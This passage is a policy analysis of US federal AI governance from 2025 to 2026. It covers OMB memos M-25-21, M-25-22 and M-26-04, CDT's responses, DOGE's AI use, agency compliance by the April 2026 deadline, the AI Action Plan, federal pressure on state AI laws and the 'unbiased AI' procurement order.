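Other terms are meant to prevent vendor lock-in, where changing suppliers becomes too expensive. They can require vendors to share knowledge with the agency, make data and models portable, give it rights to code and models produced under the contract, and disclose how licensing and pricing work. Agencies must also be able to test systems regularly with their own data, which vendors should not be able to see. Contracts for high-impact AI must ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices.

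Commentators disagreed on how much of Biden's purchasing policy the new rules preserved. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found the continuity "more striking than the change". Goodman's *Accelerating AI in the US Government* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) said the new memo "all but erases" its predecessor and drops any discussion of "responsibility". The White House also presented the policies as a fundamental shift from Biden's.

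The text of M-25-22 is closer to Brookings' reading than to Goodman's. It still aims to help agencies "acquire AI responsibly", and it addresses competition, risk and performance, as did M-24-18, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024). Goodman's criticism is stronger on some details. M-24-18 had additional rules for buying generative AI and biometric systems, while M-25-22 promises "playbooks". M-24-18 also told agencies to bring existing contracts for rights- and safety-impacting AI into compliance by December 2024, but M-25-22 doesn't apply to existing contracts until they are renewed. Chief AI officers no longer have to send OMB the progress notices and coordination plans that M-24-18 required. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described this change as removing "burdensome agency reporting requirements".

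M-25-21 mostly kept the offices and procedures that Biden set up inside agencies, but people outside government lost notice, consultation and the ability to opt out. In *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, Wildgen focused her criticism on civil rights. She was writing for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that had signed the ACLU's letter. The ACLU was milder and credited the guidance with keeping several critical safeguards.

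### Anex-Ries's response and the problem of DOGE

Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at CDT who works on equity and civic technology, called it "encouraging" that the guidance directed agencies to address AI risks. He told FedScoop that the guidance kept "core AI governance requirements" on paper, including heightened safeguards for high-risk systems, but that "it remains to be seen how faithfully this guidance will be implemented."

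Anex-Ries saw the similarities as a reason for agencies to refine their existing work, and told IAPP they had no cause to "throw everything out". He also thought a single high-impact category would be much easier to apply than Biden's two. In his quoted remarks, he did not mention the loss of notice or explicit bias testing, although CDT had asked for both three weeks earlier.

His main doubt was whether the rules would reach DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting group. In its March comments, CDT (2025) had expressed "deep alarm" at reports that DOGE was using AI to help decide on layoffs and spending cuts. CDT cited a Washington Post report that DOGE was feeding sensitive federal data into AI and a Wired report that DOGE was working on software to automate firings. It objected that the public lacked basic information about how DOGE protected this data and whether AI was driving its decisions.

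Anex-Ries said the "true test" would be how OMB worked with all agencies, "including DOGE", to apply the requirements promptly and openly (Washington Technology, *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented in practice*, 2025). An OMB spokeswoman did not immediately answer FedScoop's question about how the guidance would apply to DOGE. On April 16, members of Congress told Vought in a letter that DOGE was using AI "without standards or regard for sensitive data" (Office of Rep. Beyer, *Congressional letter to administration on DOGE use of AI*, 2025).

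The reported uses were the kind that M-25-21 was written to control. Its list of presumed high-impact uses includes AI that helps determine whether federal employees keep their jobs, if the output is a principal basis for the decision. But the memo's main deadline, for agencies to document their safeguards, was April 2026. That was too late to check the layoffs and cuts that had alarmed CDT, because DOGE was most active in the first half of 2025. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* described DOGE's status a year after its creation as unclear. M-25-21 also sets no penalty for agencies that ignore it, and to enforce it, OMB would have had to confront a group that the president had created by executive order.

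### What agencies had done by the April 2026 deadline

In autumn 2025, agencies began publishing their plans for complying with M-25-21. FedScoop found that most agencies adopted OMB's definition of high-impact AI but differed in how they identified such uses and applied the safeguards. The National Archives planned to allow waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. The Federation of American Scientists argued that the memo's greater reliance on agency discretion made consistent implementation harder.

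The 2025 inventories, which agencies published from January 2026 after a government shutdown delayed them, show how agencies used that discretion. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a total of about 3,600 uses. Agencies labeled 12% of them high-impact, whereas in 2024 they labeled roughly 16% rights- or safety-impacting. Part of the drop comes from NASA, which went from 18 listed uses to 425, mostly by reporting research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the high-impact share would be about 14%.

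Agencies also ruled out 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact, about one for every four that they did label high-impact. Many said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on Biden's AI policies, said the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision-making process at all. Biden's memo had used the same phrase, but the new memo, M-25-21, made it easier to exploit by letting officials below the chief AI officer apply it.

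When the compliance deadline arrived on April 3, 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The results, in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, were mixed:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them.
- The Labor Department reported that it had implemented every practice and had paused or ended uses that fell short. It listed one high-impact use.
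- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no completed independent review and monitoring procedures still in progress.
- The State Department gave no information about an appeals process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.
- The Energy Department relabeled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the practices.
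- The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updated inventories and did not respond.

Some of the missing departments make decisions with serious consequences for individuals. Homeland Security, for example, was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

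The updated inventories are evidence that the deadline had some effect, since agencies documented safeguards and withdrew a few systems. They are weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because agencies reported on themselves. Friedler also noted that Veterans Affairs published more detail about its protections in 2024 than in 2025.

Hardly any agency used a waiver. The Energy Department reported one, for a document-search tool that it had not classified as high-impact. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that waivers were worth watching as a sign of how implementation was going. Judging by the inventories, reclassification deserves at least as much attention, since an agency doesn't need a waiver for a system it has ruled out of the high-impact category.

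Anex-Ries was less patient than a year earlier. He pointed out that agencies had been working on these practices since March 2024 and said it was "pretty concerning" if some still struggled to report progress. Later that month he published a review of the guidance's first year. In its summary, CDT (2026) described "progress on paper, but gaps in practice" because agencies were adopting AI rapidly, often with fewer resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressures.

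The dispute over classification has since extended to federal hiring. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21 lists "preemployment screening" among its presumed high-impact uses, so the exemption depends on whether the AI only supports a decision or is a principal basis for it. A tool that ranks applicants can still determine which applications a hiring manager reads.

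## The July 2025 AI Action Plan and CDT's objections

The White House released America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, one day after the deadline in Executive Order 14179. The first of its three pillars, on innovation, covers deregulation, open models, AI testing and the government's own use of AI. The second covers data centers, the power grid and chip manufacturing, and the third covers exports, export controls and the security risks of advanced models. Hujber, writing for the nonprofit SSTI, counted more than 90 recommended federal actions.

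The plan has less legal force than an executive order. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) notes that it recommends actions to agencies, mostly without deadlines, so its value depended on later orders and agency decisions. On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed three executive orders, which do bind agencies. According to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*, one created a program to export American AI, another opened federal land to data centers and their power supply, and the third told agencies to use only "neutral, nonpartisan" models. Of the provisions that CDT criticized, only the one on neutral models became binding that day.

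### CDT's March requests and the plan

The table compares CDT's March requests with the plan's text, as reproduced in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

| CDT's request | Result | What the plan recommends |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions on open-weight models | Met | Leave release decisions to developers and create "a supportive environment" |
| Priority for the National AI Research Resource | Mostly met | More private computing, models and data for the pilot, and the foundations of a lasting operation |
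| NIST work on testing and measurement | Mostly met | Measurement research, evaluation guidelines for agencies and regular meetings with researchers |
| Keep and expand the Chief AI Officers Council | Mostly met | Make the council the main venue for coordinating AI adoption |
| Build on the AI Risk Management Framework | Partly reversed | Remove references to three topics |
| FTC action against unfit or deceptive AI | Mostly reversed | Review Biden-era investigations and orders for burdens on innovation |
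| Independent oversight of national security uses | Ignored | Faster adoption and technical standards, with no oversight body |

The plan supports open-weight models for their value to startups, researchers and businesses, an argument close to CDT's. But CDT had also asked the government to monitor whether open models might one day need limits. The plan recommends testing advanced models for security risks but includes no process for deciding when an open model is too dangerous to release. An analyst in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Opportunities and Risks Trump's AI Action Plan* described this choice as accepting extra risk in exchange for faster adoption and a stronger position against China.

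The recommendations on evaluations come closest to the AI Governance Lab's subject. Under them, NIST would support the science of measuring AI and help agencies test systems for "compliance with existing law", which could include civil rights law. They include no request for guidance on whether measurements are valid, the problem Winecoff and Bogen had written about. They also give civil society groups no specific role, and the twice-yearly meetings are for federal agencies and the research community.

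CDT wanted the Chief AI Officers Council to coordinate oversight as well as adoption, but the plan mentions only adoption. The plan recommends that agencies give frontier language models to every employee whose work could benefit, as far as practicable, and adds no safeguards for people affected by AI decisions. It discusses AI in court only as a source of fake evidence, and omits CDT's request that prosecutors disclose AI-generated evidence and leads.

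CDT had asked for more FTC enforcement. The plan recommends reviewing every FTC investigation begun under Biden for "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation", and seeking to modify or cancel past orders that unduly burden it. The FTC could still bring new cases against deceptive sellers, but the plan does not encourage it to.

On national security, the plan recommends an AI assurance standard for intelligence agencies and more work on the Defense Department's responsible AI guidance. It includes none of the outside checks CDT wanted, such as declassification reviews and regular reports to Congress.

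The matches are not evidence that CDT changed the plan. The AI Alliance, another respondent, also requested support for open models and the research resource, and opposed export controls on open models. Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter according to the Wikipedia article *AI Action Plan*, already favored open models, and CDT had cited his writing on them in March. Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* credited public comments in general, saying that "some of the experts' messages" had reached the White House.

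### Jain's statement

Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy, called the plan "a missed opportunity" in a statement published in Tech Policy Press's *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025). Jain praised the plan's promotion of open models, its support for evaluations and its greater attention to the security of AI systems. But he called it "highly unbalanced" because it promoted AI while largely failing to address how the technology could harm people.

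His criticism fits the plan's treatment of everyday harms. None of its recommended actions targets discrimination by AI systems, and privacy comes up mainly in passages on scientific data and government purchasing.

The criticism is less fair to the plan's proposals on catastrophic risks. The plan recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, test advanced models for their potential use in cyberattacks and weapons development. It also recommends research into how models work internally and how to control them. One of its firmest proposals would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen orders and customers, and would enforce that requirement rather than rely on voluntary promises.

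Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, therefore read the plan as increasing oversight of AI while avoiding "hard and fast regulations". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* defended that approach, arguing that information sharing, oversight and research could reduce risks without sweeping rules. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* was also fairly positive but noted that companies had no obligation to evaluate their models, which supports Jain.

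### Pressure on states over their AI laws

Jain's first objection was that the administration should not hinder state officials responding to "real and documented harms". The plan recommends that federal agencies "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related discretionary money, and limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". It also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examine whether state AI rules interfere with its powers.

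The plan qualifies this by saying that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. It does not define a prudent law or a burdensome one. Suppose a state requires employers to test hiring software for bias, then applies for a federal grant to train workers in AI. One official might see no connection between the two. Another might decide that the law will discourage local employers from using AI, leaving trainees with fewer jobs and making the grant less effective. The plan's wording allows either conclusion, so a state would have trouble knowing in advance which laws put its funding at risk. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports also complained about this uncertainty.

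Trump argued that the country needed "a single federal standard, not 50 different states regulating" the industry, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan*. NetChoice, a technology trade group, praised the plan's focus on cutting red tape and its "regulatory humility". Conflicting state rules do raise costs for companies that sell the same product nationwide. But the plan contained no federal standard to replace state laws, so weakening them would have left some harms without any specific rule. Cody Venzke of the ACLU pointed out that the Senate had just voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

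The administration went further on December 11, 2025, after Congress had again failed to pass a moratorium. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) says the new order, Executive Order 14365, warned of a "patchwork" of laws that would be costly to follow and harm innovation. The order:

- created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws;
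- made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money;
- told agencies to explore making discretionary grants conditional on states not passing or enforcing AI laws, according to *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025);
- started a process at the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models, which Wiley Rein's *White House Issues Executive Order to Promote National AI Policy Framework* describes.

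The National Law Review noted that the order did not itself override any state law. The order also told White House advisers to exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI from any proposal for federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. These exceptions partly clarify the "prudent laws" sentence, but they do not cover state rules against discrimination by private companies.

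The order gave the FTC a role nearly opposite to the enforcement CDT had wanted against sellers of bad AI. It told the commission's chair to use the ban on deceptive practices against state laws that require "alterations" to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, according to Arroyo in Lawfare. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law.

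By then Colorado had replaced its law with one based mainly on notice, which the governor signed in May 2026. EPIC said the new version removed many of the safety and testing requirements. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the earlier act, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. The suits may have encouraged the change, but Colorado had amended the act before, so federal pressure was probably not the only cause.

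Congress has moved toward a narrower law. A June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would block some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would keep state rules for businesses that use AI, such as employers with hiring software. On November 19, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive.

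That version may have better prospects in the next Congress, because Democrats will hold both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). This version would give companies a national minimum and preserve the states' power to do more, which Jain had defended, but it would not give Trump the single standard he asked for.

### Who decides what counts as unbiased AI

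Jain's second objection was that the government should not act as "a Ministry of AI Truth". The plan recommends that the government contract only with developers of advanced language models who ensure their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), turned this into two rules. Models must be "truth-seeking", which means accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. They must also show "ideological neutrality" and not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

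The order gives three examples of the problem. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. A third asserted that nobody should "misgender" a person, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. In remarks included in Hendrix's *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends*, Trump promised at the signing event that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness, and strict impartiality".

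CDT called neutrality "an impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Jain argued in a story carried by Jewish World Review that the order itself was not neutral, because it ruled out certain left-leaning ideas and no right-leaning ones. The order's text supports him, since its description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" and it has no matching list of right-leaning ideas. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, told reporters that DEI was "really" the main target. The neutrality rule is worded broadly enough to cover conservative dogma too, but vendors have a clear hint that DEI-related output is more likely to lose them a contract.

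The historical pictures were a failure, and an agency has good reason not to buy a model that gets such facts wrong, but the rule on truth already covers that case. Neutrality is harder to enforce because many questions have no neutral answer. The story that quoted Jain noted that an answer on gun control can seem moderate in one country and radical in another. Some supporters of the wider plan agreed that neutrality is hard to enforce. R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* called it a worthy goal that does not translate into concrete, easily enforced policy.

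The policy's legality may depend on its scope. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the government can choose to buy only services that meet its criteria, but may not punish a company for offering other customers AI that conveys ideas the government dislikes. The plan's wording comes close to that limit because it applies to developers and "their systems" in general. The order is narrower. It covers the models agencies buy and states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. A company could sell a neutral model to agencies and a different one to the public, but maintaining two versions costs money, so some companies might adjust a single model to suit the government.

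OMB explained how to apply the order in memo M-26-04, which it issued on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. The memo, by Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, relies mostly on disclosure. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- its acceptable use policy;
- a summary of the model, its training and its known risks;
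- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests and the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers. They can also ask what a vendor changed to comply with rules from any government other than the federal one. That includes states, so a vendor might have to report changes it made for a law like Colorado's.

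The memo sets no minimum neutrality score for meeting the contract. One test it mentions uses pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a vendor could ask a model for 100 essays supporting stricter gun laws and 100 supporting looser ones. If the model refused 2 of the requests for stricter laws and 12 of the others, the gap would suggest a bias. However, equal refusal rates would not prove that the essays were equally accurate or persuasive.

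M-26-04 addresses part of Jain's criticism. It restates the neutrality rule without the words "such as DEI" and does not mention DEI elsewhere. It also tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable. But agencies still have the kind of discretion CDT had objected to. They judge whether a vendor has complied and can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The order makes the vendor pay for removing the model.

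Critics have also found the memo too weak. Merve Hickok argued in Lawfare in March 2026 that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable, ideally before extending them. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

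### The edit to the AI Risk Management Framework

The plan also recommends that NIST remove all mentions of misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Jain saw no reason to weaken the framework by removing "some of the real risks that AI poses".

The administration justified the recommendation on free speech grounds. It appears under a heading about protecting "Free Speech and American Values", and the plan argues that government policy should not interfere with free expression in AI. On this view, official guidance that treats misinformation as a risk could encourage companies to suppress lawful opinions. The concern is reasonable in principle, but *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, found that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, so that part of the recommendation would change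 nothing.

How much the edit would weaken the framework depends on what NIST counts as a reference to DEI. Removing only the phrase itself would leave the framework's general advice on fairness in place. If NIST adopted the much broader meaning used in Executive Order 14319, it could also remove advice on finding biased results. The plan does not require NIST to stop addressing discrimination that is already illegal.

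The plan set no deadline for the revision, and it is unclear whether NIST has made it. Because the framework is voluntary, companies that already test for bias could keep doing so under any version. Small businesses without their own experts would lose more, and CDT had said they most needed NIST's help in judging AI products.
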